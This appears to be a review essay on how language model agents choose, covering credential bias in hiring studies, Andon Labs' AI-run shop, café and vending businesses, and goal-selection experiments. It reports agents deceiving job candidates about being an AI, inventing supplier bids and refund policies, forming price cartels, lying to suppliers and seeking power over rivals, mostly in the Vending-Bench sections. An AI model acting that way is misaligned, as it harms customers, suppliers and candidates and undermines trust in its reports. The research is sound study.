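Howell and colleagues argue that prestige was not evidence in their audit, because the papers were identical whichever university appeared on them. That is true of the qualities a reviewer can judge from the text. But reviewers take other qualities on trust, such as whether a laboratory ran its experiments carefully. The model could not have known that the researchers had assigned the universities at random, so using the university as a clue to those other qualities could have been reasonable given what it knew. To show an error, researchers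 would also need to know how well prestige predicts them.

They would also need to know what the model associates with prestige. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure (a permanent post) to far more of the authors at prestigious universities, whereas in reality tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. A model that made the same error when judging candidates would misjudge them even when a credential was informative. However, the CVs came from a different model than the reviews, so they don't directly explain the review scores.

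### Hiring and other gatekeeping

Results from hiring studies are less consistent. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models score how well résumés matched jobs in 40 occupations. The study varied the applicants' names and replaced their colleges with Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known colleges. The college affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did. It affected Llama 3.1's scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for Llama 3.

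However, when education affects a model's scores, it does not always favor prestigious schools. Some older models scored graduates of historically Black colleges higher than Ivy League graduates, by as much as 0.46 points out of 10 for Llama 1 in one group of occupations. In newer models, the effects were often tiny. The reported averages never exceeded 0.01 points in either direction for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and they stayed below 0.04 for Llama 3.1. Counting the occupations where education had an effect therefore makes the problem look larger than the score differences do.

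*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring (2026)*, an early-stage study, also found that a model gave education minimal weight when matching freelancers with projects. This may be because freelancers' profiles list their skills, which are more direct evidence of ability than a degree.

Names had little effect in several of these studies. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found no significant effect of Anglo, Latino or Arabic names, and Iso and colleagues found no clear gender or racial bias in the GPT models. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid racial and gender bias, but not bias based on institutional prestige. If so, developers can change a model's defaults about people through training. But none of the audits compared models before and after such training.

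Some models even favor people with less status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, every model granted every request, so the researchers made the models choose one requester, first between two people from different countries and then among four people of different academic rank.

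Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose the requester from the Global South (broadly, poorer countries) in 87%, 80% and 75% of decisions. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so in 30% and 15%. The large models seemed to respond mainly to need. When the two requesters' countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the Global South requester was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT-4o.

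People have shown the opposite tendency. AlDahoul and colleagues based their design on an experiment that sent professors real emails requesting paywalled articles or datasets. Requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive articles than those with German names, and requesters at institutions in the Global South were less likely to receive datasets. The comparison is loose because the professors could help everyone who wrote to them, but the large models did not simply reproduce this human bias.

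The models' choices were still highly concentrated. Among the four academic ranks, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so in about 95%. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but it chose the tenured professor in 73% of decisions about who should receive the CV. So models don't always favor the most senior requester, and a model can be almost completely predictable without deferring to status.

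### Does screening find the better candidate?

Measuring how often a model picks the wrong person requires candidates who differ in quality, which an audit with identical files doesn't have. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. They started from a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés and could decline to choose.

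When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models picked the better candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which system had written the résumés. With three differences, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 96%.

For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose. GPT-5 picked the worse candidate in less than 1% of all pairs, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in roughly 18%. A refusal does little harm if a person then reads the two files, but an agent that hires alone has to choose, and Castleman and colleagues did not report what determines its choice in those cases.

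In their tests with pairs of equally good candidates, the models should have declined to choose, but most of them picked a candidate in more than 10% of pairs. Some gave untrue reasons for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Close decisions like these leave the most room for a default, such as favoring a particular university.

The models also chose correctly slightly more often when a pair differed in educational credentials (85%) than when it differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81%). This may not be a bias, since a degree is easier to check on a résumé. But a model may miss some of the qualities that would be reasons not to rely on the degree.

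The study scored the models' choices against the job advertisement, not against how well people did the job. If an employer asks for a degree that the work doesn't require, a model that prefers the graduate is scored as correct. The study also did not compare the models with human recruiters. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés posted online, with qualifications altered in the same way, so the main results probably overstate how accurate the models are.

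### Vague criteria

A job advertisement is a fairly narrow instruction because it lists what the employer wants, whereas "hire someone good" leaves the agent to decide what "good" means. None of these studies of credentials varied how vaguely the criterion was stated. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of their prompts, but the versions were not meant to differ in vagueness. *Can AI Judge You? (2026)* varied the form of the answer, not how much the model had to decide for itself. It found that relevant changes to a résumé often changed models' detailed numerical scores but not their yes-or-no decisions, and that when models compared several résumés, the order of the résumés affected their judgments.

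The strategy study comes closer to testing the effect of breadth, because its instructions ranged from an open question to a request for pros and cons. That request adds guidance without removing an option, as does telling an agent to compare the profits of several shops. It changed the advice little, which is some evidence that breadth was not the main cause of the uniform advice. But even the open question offered only two options, and asking a model to weigh pros and cons guides it less than asking it to calculate a profit.

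Agents may still give credentials more weight when the criterion is vague, because a degree from a famous university is weak evidence of many qualities, while a bookkeeping test is strong evidence of one. If the owner asks for accurate accounts, the agent can rely on the test. But if the owner asks only for someone good, it may be unclear which test matters, and the degree is relevant to almost anything "good" could mean. Relying on the degree might then be reasonable.

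That is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been observed. To test it, researchers could give models the same applicants under two instructions, "hire the best person" and "hire the person who will keep the most accurate accounts", with the test results in every file. If the gap between universities were wider under the broad instruction, its breadth would be part of the cause. Giving human recruiters both instructions would show whether they react the same way.

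## What agents did when given a business to run

Since 2025, Andon Labs has had language model agents run several small businesses with real money and different amounts of freedom. It gave an agent in San Francisco a shop lease and a goal, and one in Stockholm a café. An agent in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a vending business and a hint about what to sell. If broad mandates lead to conventional choices, the San Francisco shop should be the most conventional of the three.

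### Andon Market

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in the wealthy Cow Hollow district for $7,500 a month, according to The Star. In their launch post, they say they left it to an agent called Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", as Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt is to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, writes Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The mandate had one limit. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store, notes Stan (2026) in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, so the agent could choose only what kind.

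Luna opened a lifestyle boutique. The website it wrote for Andon Market (2026) advertises "a curated boutique for slow living" and lists art prints, books, games, candles, stationery, honey, olive oil, and clothing with the shop's logo. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), a boutique with such stock would be unremarkable in that district if a person ran it. The reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* thought the shop looked like any other boutique with mediocre home decor, and guessed that Amazon sold most of the items. Luna did order much of the stock from Amazon, according to Schäfer.

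These are impressions, and nobody has counted what human founders open with $100,000 on that street. The street is known for yoga studios, jewelry stores and sidewalk cafés, so Luna may have chosen a boutique to suit the neighborhood and might have chosen differently elsewhere. Some of the stock was also unusual for a shop about slow living. Luna sold prints of its own art, and its bookshelf included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of advanced AI.

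Thirteen days into the project, Luna replied to skeptical comments from the forum Hacker News in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. One commenter had asked why it didn't just mine Bitcoin and run the store as a hobby. Luna answered that a real business teaches it things "pure computation can't", such as how to deal with vendors who stop replying. It did not compare the expected profits, though mining might well have lost money too. Luna then said the real experiment was whether an AI can build something that matters to a neighborhood, although Andon Labs had asked for a profit.

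People admire a shop with a purpose, so Luna's reply fits the idea that models lean toward prestigious choices. But the reply is also publicity, and Luna wrote it after making the decision. A model's stated reasons may not match what produced its choice. Similarly, the models that Twist and colleagues tested often recommended one programming language and used another.

Luna hired much as a small employer would, with job listings and phone interviews. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. It paid one clerk, Felix, $24 an hour and two women $22, and said the difference was due to his greater experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the staff's pay.

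In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to Stan, it recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and then assess the employee. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then showed little deference to credentials when recommending a replacement. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the candidate had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right qualifications.

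The shop has lost money throughout. It was down $13,000 within weeks of opening on April 10. According to Schäfer, just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained after about four months. Luna had sold about 800 items for roughly $25,000, while the computing power to run it had cost about $26,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays that an SFGate reporter put the balance at $60,000 in September.

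The balance probably makes the business look healthier than it is. It fell by $38,000 despite $25,000 in sales, which implies spending of about $63,000. But four months of rent ($30,000), the computing bill, and one clerk at $22 an hour for the shop's advertised 56 hours a week would cost about $77,000 before any stock, so some of these bills have probably gone to another account. Felix told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years, which gave Luna room to learn without pressure to make a profit.

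The rent also makes it hard to blame the concept for the losses. Sales over four months did not cover the rent for that period, even before the cost of the goods. The founders had chosen the location before Luna decided what to sell, and a repair shop there would have owed the same $7,500 a month.

### The Stockholm café

In Stockholm, Andon Labs chose the type of business in advance. It told Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000.

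*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a news agency report in Nova News, describes Mona's café as looking like any other, with avocado toast, foamy lattes, small plants and gray walls. It is unclear how much of the decor Mona chose. Because the instruction already specified a café, a typical menu is weaker evidence about broad mandates than Luna's choice of a boutique.

Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with bakery wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The police returned its first permit application, which included a sketch of a street that Mona had never seen. This detail comes from Andon Labs' own account, which Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

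Its purchases were much worse. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and nine liters of coconut milk. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

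Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an earlier order falls outside the window, Mona has no record of placing it. That would explain duplicate orders, but not the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. Mona chose those deliberately because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, which was an unusual but bad solution to a real problem.

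The restaurateur Artem Yatsenko instead blames an instruction to run a café that came without a proper framework, rather than a stupid AI, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026). A rule such as "check the stock list before every order" would probably have prevented some of the waste. But it would do so by compensating for a poor memory, so its success would not show that the broad mandate had made Mona's taste more conventional.

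By May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on one-time setup costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November 2026 the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Project Vend

The agent running Anthropic's office shop had the most specific instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the prompt told it to make a profit by stocking "popular products" from wholesalers. Taken literally, this is an instruction to be conventional, although Anthropic also told Claudius that it could try more unusual items.

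An employee jokingly asked Claudius for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, and others followed with similar orders. Claudius began to call these "specialty metal items". It also found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, and it launched a preorder service for special requests after an employee suggested it.

This counts against a simple version of the thesis. A single joke was enough to move Claudius away from snacks, much as existing code moved Zhu and colleagues' coding agents away from their defaults. But customers supplied the unusual ideas, so the episode doesn't show that Claudius would have thought of one by itself. The cubes also lost money at first. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and the shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius bought a large number of cubes and then sold them at a loss.

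Claudius passed up another unusual order, which would have earned it up to $85. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius was selling tungsten cubes, so it evidently had no general aversion to odd products. Inattention therefore explains the missed sale better than a preference for conventional products does.

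One of Claudius's costliest habits was a common retail practice, the staff discount. This costs a shop little when staff make up few of its customers, but Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. On an item bought for $2 and sold for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.

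For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the shop expanded to two more cities. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed branded merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit, and its most popular custom product was a stress ball. Some tungsten cubes, an unusual product that had earlier lost money, became profitable after the price changed, especially once Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

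One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a new procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic. But the model and the tools changed over the same period, so the procedure's effect can't be separated from theirs. The procedure did not rule out any product, so it resembles an instruction to compare the profits of several shops before opening one.

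Adding a boss helped less. Anthropic made another agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive and gave it a tool for setting sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explains more of the evidence than a preference for convention does. Wanting to please everyone would lead a shopkeeper to stock tungsten cubes, sell them too cheaply and hand out discounts, whereas a conventional shopkeeper would probably not have stocked the cubes at all.

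A test outside Anthropic, at the *Wall Street Journal*, had a similar result. According to Futurism, agents with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. The *Journal*'s reporters had set out to manipulate the agents.

### Four kinds of decision

The table sorts the agents' decisions in the three businesses by whether they were typical for that kind of business and whether they made sense given what the agent could know. The labels are judgments, because nobody has measured how often human shopkeepers make the same choices.

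| | Andon Market | Stockholm café | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional and sensible | Selling local artists' work on consignment | Wholesale accounts, outdoor seating | Branded merchandise |
| Conventional and costly | Possibly the boutique itself | Not established | Staff discount, $3 Coke Zero |
| Unconventional | The agent's own prints, books on AI risk | Canned tomatoes in fresh sandwiches | Tungsten cubes |
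| Plain error | Toilet seat covers as merchandise | 120 eggs without a stove | Asking for payment to an account that didn't exist |

Consignment suits a shop with little money, because the shop typically pays the artist only after a sale. Luna clearly erred when it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also scheduled its staff so badly that the shop had to close for three days in April. These failures of memory or planning cost money, but they don't resemble what a typical shopkeeper would do, so they can't support a claim about conventional choices.

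Selling candles in a boutique is a conventional choice, but ordering more when the shelves are already full could be a memory failure. A report that Luna "cannot stop ordering candles" doesn't show which explains the orders. Luna's $48 price for a book labeled $25 is also ambiguous. A deliberate markup would be an unconventional way to price a new book, but Luna may have priced it without having the publisher's price.

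Choices that were both conventional and costly matter most for the thesis, but examples of them are the hardest to find. The staff discount qualifies because simple arithmetic shows its cost and an employee explained the problem to Claudius. But customers had talked Claudius into many of its discounts, so it may have been giving in to pressure more than copying what shops do. The boutique may also qualify, but only if another shop on Union Street would have had a higher expected profit, and that comparison is missing.

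Among the three businesses, the broadest mandate led to a typical boutique and the most specific one led to tungsten cubes. This pattern fits the prediction about breadth, but the customers or the model could explain it as easily as the mandate. Claudius's customers worked at an AI company and could send it requests all day, and many tried to get it to misbehave. Luna had to choose its first stock before it had any customers. The models also differed.

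The published decisions are not a representative sample either. Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, which adds up to thousands over four months, but news reports describe only a few dozen. Reporters have little reason to cover routine decisions, such as a sensible order of wrapping paper, so counting the reported cases in each group would overstate the share of errors and oddities and probably understate the share of conventional, sensible decisions.

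### What the real shops can't settle

Each of the two 2026 shops is a single run, and another copy of Luna might have opened a café or a bookshop. Andon Labs has run more vending machines than shops. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, six models and over 500 users. But an agent running a vending machine doesn't choose what kind of business to open, so these runs don't show how often an agent would open a lifestyle boutique.

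No human founder was given the same lease, money and instruction. The closest substitutes are offhand comparisons. Petersson, for example, remarked on how soon a human boss would have fired the late employee, and Felix said a human manager would have obtained the permits for the awning and sign long ago. Both remarks are about competence and don't show whether a person would have chosen candles and art prints, though many people who open a shop on an expensive street surely would.

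Publicity also distorts the sales figures. Some customers made a special trip to Andon Market because an AI ran it, and the shop's website lists its coverage in *The New York Times* and on television. Luna conceded in its post that novelty brings people in once and that the quality of the shop has to bring them back. The shop's most unusual feature, its AI owner, came from Andon Labs. A shop with the same stock and an unknown human owner might have sold less, in which case the figures overstate the appeal of the shop's concept. But people who come to see an AI may buy less than ordinary shoppers, so sales per visitor could be biased in either direction.

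Human help makes it harder to tell whose decisions the results reflect. Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone, and that it turned to a human "Board" when tools broke or it was unsure about strategy. The SFGate reporter had the impression that people still approved everything. According to Slashdot, Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, and he sometimes ignored Luna's requests so he could stay on the sales floor.

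Accounts differ on who decided to leave price tags off the shop's goods. The founders told *The New York Times*, whose report The Star republished, that they had done it so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for the price. Schäfer attributes the idea to Luna and adds that the staff eventually put tags on against its instructions. If the founders' version is right, one of the shop's strangest features, and any sales lost because of it, did not reflect the agent's taste.

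### Simulated businesses that maximize profit

Simulations avoid some of these problems because researchers can repeat them and the simulated customers don't visit out of curiosity. In Andon Labs' original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent could search for products, email suppliers, and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent handled the simulated physical work.

The newer version runs for one simulated year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* summarizes the prompt as emphasizing maximizing profit and giving the agent full authority to act without a user's input. The agent can choose how to run the business, but not the type of business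 or the single number used to judge it.

The best agents make money under these conditions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard with an average final balance of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model also made up supplier bids.

A competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena places several agents in one market and lets them email, trade and send each other money. In a July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. This gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of its rivals' customers.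 Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either competitor.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School found misconduct across a wider range of models. They worked with Andon Labs to put 20 models in charge of a simulated vending business for a year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. In some runs an agent operated alone, and in others four agents shared a market. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited legal or ethical shortcuts.

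The agents denied refunds by passing off defects as normal variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. They also agreed on prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was charging less than the agreed price. Soltes argues that the agents did all of this deliberately to raise profits.

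The agents had to pay for the text they generated, so careful reasoning reduced their profit. Their reasoning logs show that they moved from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. Like any other default, a blanket refusal saves the expense of looking at facts that might change the decision. This default was harsh, whereas Claudius's was generous. If real businesses also charge agents for their computing, as Luna's bill suggests they might need to, agents may rely more on defaults of all kinds.

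However, the misconduct is not evidence that the agents were original. Price-fixing and bluffing about a rival's quote are standard examples in economics courses, and the machines sold ordinary snacks and drinks. The agents differed from the real shopkeepers in how hard they pursued profit. No one has measured whether their choices were also rarer than the shopkeepers' choices.

### The target, the simulation or the model

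An explicit profit goal can't fully explain this difference, because all three real businesses had one too. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit and Mona to run a profitable café, and Claudius's prompt mentioned both profit and bankruptcy. The simulations also told agents to maximize profit and scored them only on money. Mona, by contrast, also had to be friendly and easygoing, which could have discouraged it from treating customers harshly.

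Project Vend offers some evidence that numerical targets are not enough either. The agent Seymour Cash announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and banned prices with a margin under 50%, but it still approved most requests for leniency. An agent can evidently announce strict targets without acting on them, at least when real customers keep asking for favors.

The choice of model matters. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that, given the same simulated target, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceived others and sought power over them, while Opus 4.8 did neither. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and it earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception had returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

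In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one in ten comparisons of this size. The counts alone are weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to form them, though the deceptive messages support the same conclusion.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, so newer models are not consistently worse. Misconduct also appeared before the real shops opened. Opus 4.6 was already running simulated vending machines in February 2026, two months before Luna opened its shop with a model of the same generation. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them and obtained a 40% discount. Petersson nevertheless sees a trend. He told *Inc.* that developers increasingly train models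 to be "more ruthless and follow goals", as Barmann reports.

Agents may be less honest in a simulation because they suspect that no real person will be harmed. Fable 5's reasoning is some evidence against this explanation. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 knew or suspected that the business was simulated but did not use this to justify price-fixing, though its stated reasoning may omit some of what influenced the choice.

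Simulated and real businesses also give agents different opportunities for such behavior. The Arena gives agents competitors who answer email and can agree on prices within minutes, while news coverage of Luna mentions no approach to neighboring shops. Claudius had customers who pressed it for discounts in a chat channel, whereas simulated customers cannot keep teasing an agent for months. Luna had a clear chance to gain by staying silent when it interviewed job candidates, and it sometimes did so. Such behavior therefore does occur in real businesses, and fewer opportunities could partly explain why reporters have found less of it there.

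The available comparisons change the instruction, the setting and usually the model together. Andon Labs could isolate the effect of the instruction by running one model in the same simulated shop and telling it to run the shop well in some runs, make a profit in others, and maximize the final balance in the rest. If the agent also chose the type of shop, and customer demand favored different types in different runs, the experiment would show whether a more specific goal changes what the agent sells as well as how honestly it sells it.

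## What agents do when told to choose their own goals

Luna was given a shop and told to make a profit, but some agents are told only to do what they want. No mandate is broader, so if breadth makes agents conventional, the effect should be strongest here. These choices are also hard to score, because regret is measured against a goal and the agent has no goal until it picks one. Experiments of this kind can show whether agents' choices cluster and whether they resemble people's, but they rarely show whether another choice would have been better.

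### Six potions to choose from

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game from cognitive science in which players brew potions. In each round, a player picks one of six potions and then selects two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the sequence matches the potion's fixed recipe and stays empty otherwise.

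Players had 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, then 144 rounds in which they could brew whatever they liked. At the end, they took a surprise test covering every potion. The 175 people who played the original version earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn was largely their own choice.

Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models, including Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict human behavior. Each model could read the results of all its earlier rounds. The first column below expresses the average entropy of the choices as an effective number of potions, which would be 6 for a player who chose all six equally often.

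| | Effective number of potions | Same potion as last round | Success in free rounds | Success in final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 4.1 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

People tended to work out recipes one after another and then rotate through the ones they knew. GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe, usually an easy one, and brewed it for the rest of the game. Both had a median test score of 17%, which is what a player who knows one recipe in six would get. Claude settled on a potion without finding a recipe. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often, and it kept choosing that potion although the flask nearly always stayed empty. Unlike the other models, Gemini learned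 almost every recipe.

The researchers shuffled the potions' colors, positions and recipes between versions of the game, so no potion was typical, fashionable or prestigious. Convention therefore can't explain why the models' choices were concentrated. This concentration also differs from the kind measured across fresh sessions, where a model names an oak tree every time. GPT-5 settled on different positions in different runs but hardly moved once it had settled.

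The results are evidence against the idea that a model behaves like the median human. The median person spread their choices over nearly all the potions, while three of the five models chose one potion almost every time. Centaur spread its choices more widely than those three, but it switched potions more often than people did and learned little. People also differed more in what they learned, with a standard deviation in test scores of 32 percentage points, compared with 3 to 12 points among runs of any one model. However, Qwen's success in the free rounds varied more than people's did, probably because it depended on whether a run happened to find a recipe to repeat.

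Whether settling was a mistake depends on the goal of the game. Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behavior to reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. But the prompt described a game about creating potions and didn't ask the player to learn all the recipes. Finding one easy recipe and repeating it, as GPT-5 did, was the right strategy for filling as many flasks as possible. Gemini's strategy was right for learning, and Claude's served neither aim.

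### Reasoning and role-play

Agents usually reason before they act, so Molinaro and colleagues also asked three of the models to think through each choice step by step. Reasoning made GPT-5 settle even more firmly, with an effective number of 1.04, but it raised Qwen's to 2.1 and doubled Qwen's test score to 38%. Gemini's effective number reached 5.5, which was not significantly different from the human figure.

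The researchers also told the same three models to act like a university student in a study for course credit. This barely changed how widely GPT-5 and Qwen chose. Gemini changed potions more often than people did, and it cycled through all six in a regular order more than ten times on average, compared with about twice for people.

Renaming the potions as acrobatic moves or nonsense words did not change the main results. Claude succeeded far more often with the acrobatic moves, in 45% of rounds, but still repeated almost the same move throughout. GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat itself, often without success, when it played the original game through a web browser, so the text format was not the cause.

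In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and could abandon a half-full net when a better offer appeared. People are known to persist too long in this game. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as long as people did, and GPT-5 persisted longer. Claude abandoned its first animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training, and its resemblance to people is not conclusive.

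### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave agents a wider choice than six potions. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in ten cycles, starting each new cycle from the note it had written at the end of the previous one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when the agent wrote first.

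Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three groups by behavior. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent, for example, invented a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs in the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one of these, a Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in its next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature.

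| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each model had only three runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. If all six models drew from the same mix of behaviors, at least three of them would each behave the same way in all their runs only about 3% of the time. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2 for all six models, which may have made the runs more alike than they would be in ordinary use. But a low temperature would not explain why OpenAI's models built things while Opus wrote philosophy.

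The prompt probably encouraged some of the introspection. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and existing in cycles, but the agent had little to explore except its own notes. An agent with a web browser and a bank account might have ignored the nature of its existence. The study also had no human participants for comparison, and it's hard to say what the equivalent instruction for a person would be.

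### Free weeks in AI Village

The research group AI Digest runs AI Village, a long-term public demonstration in which agents from several companies each have a computer and internet access and share a group chat. The agents usually work towards an assigned goal, but every few weeks the organizers let them choose their own. Most of what follows comes from the project's web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries on them, and the pages carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. The organizers' messages on those pages are direct quotations.

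| Agents | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Computer-generated art, charts, a survey of learning websites | Philosophical letters | An archive of the village, a cleanup toolkit, essays |
| OpenAI | An archive of AI papers, a bot for NASA's picture of the day | Clearing their inboxes | A calendar-file checker, a set of safety principles |
| Gemini | A news digest | Catalogs of supposed computer bugs | A dashboard on the state of the village's code |

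The organizers were partly responsible for the variety in October. In the kickoff message reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), they suggested that the agents not all pick the same goal. They also ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, because the agents had been producing so many. Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote a document on AI ethics and governance. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that in August, when the agents were free to do anything, they spent most of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes.

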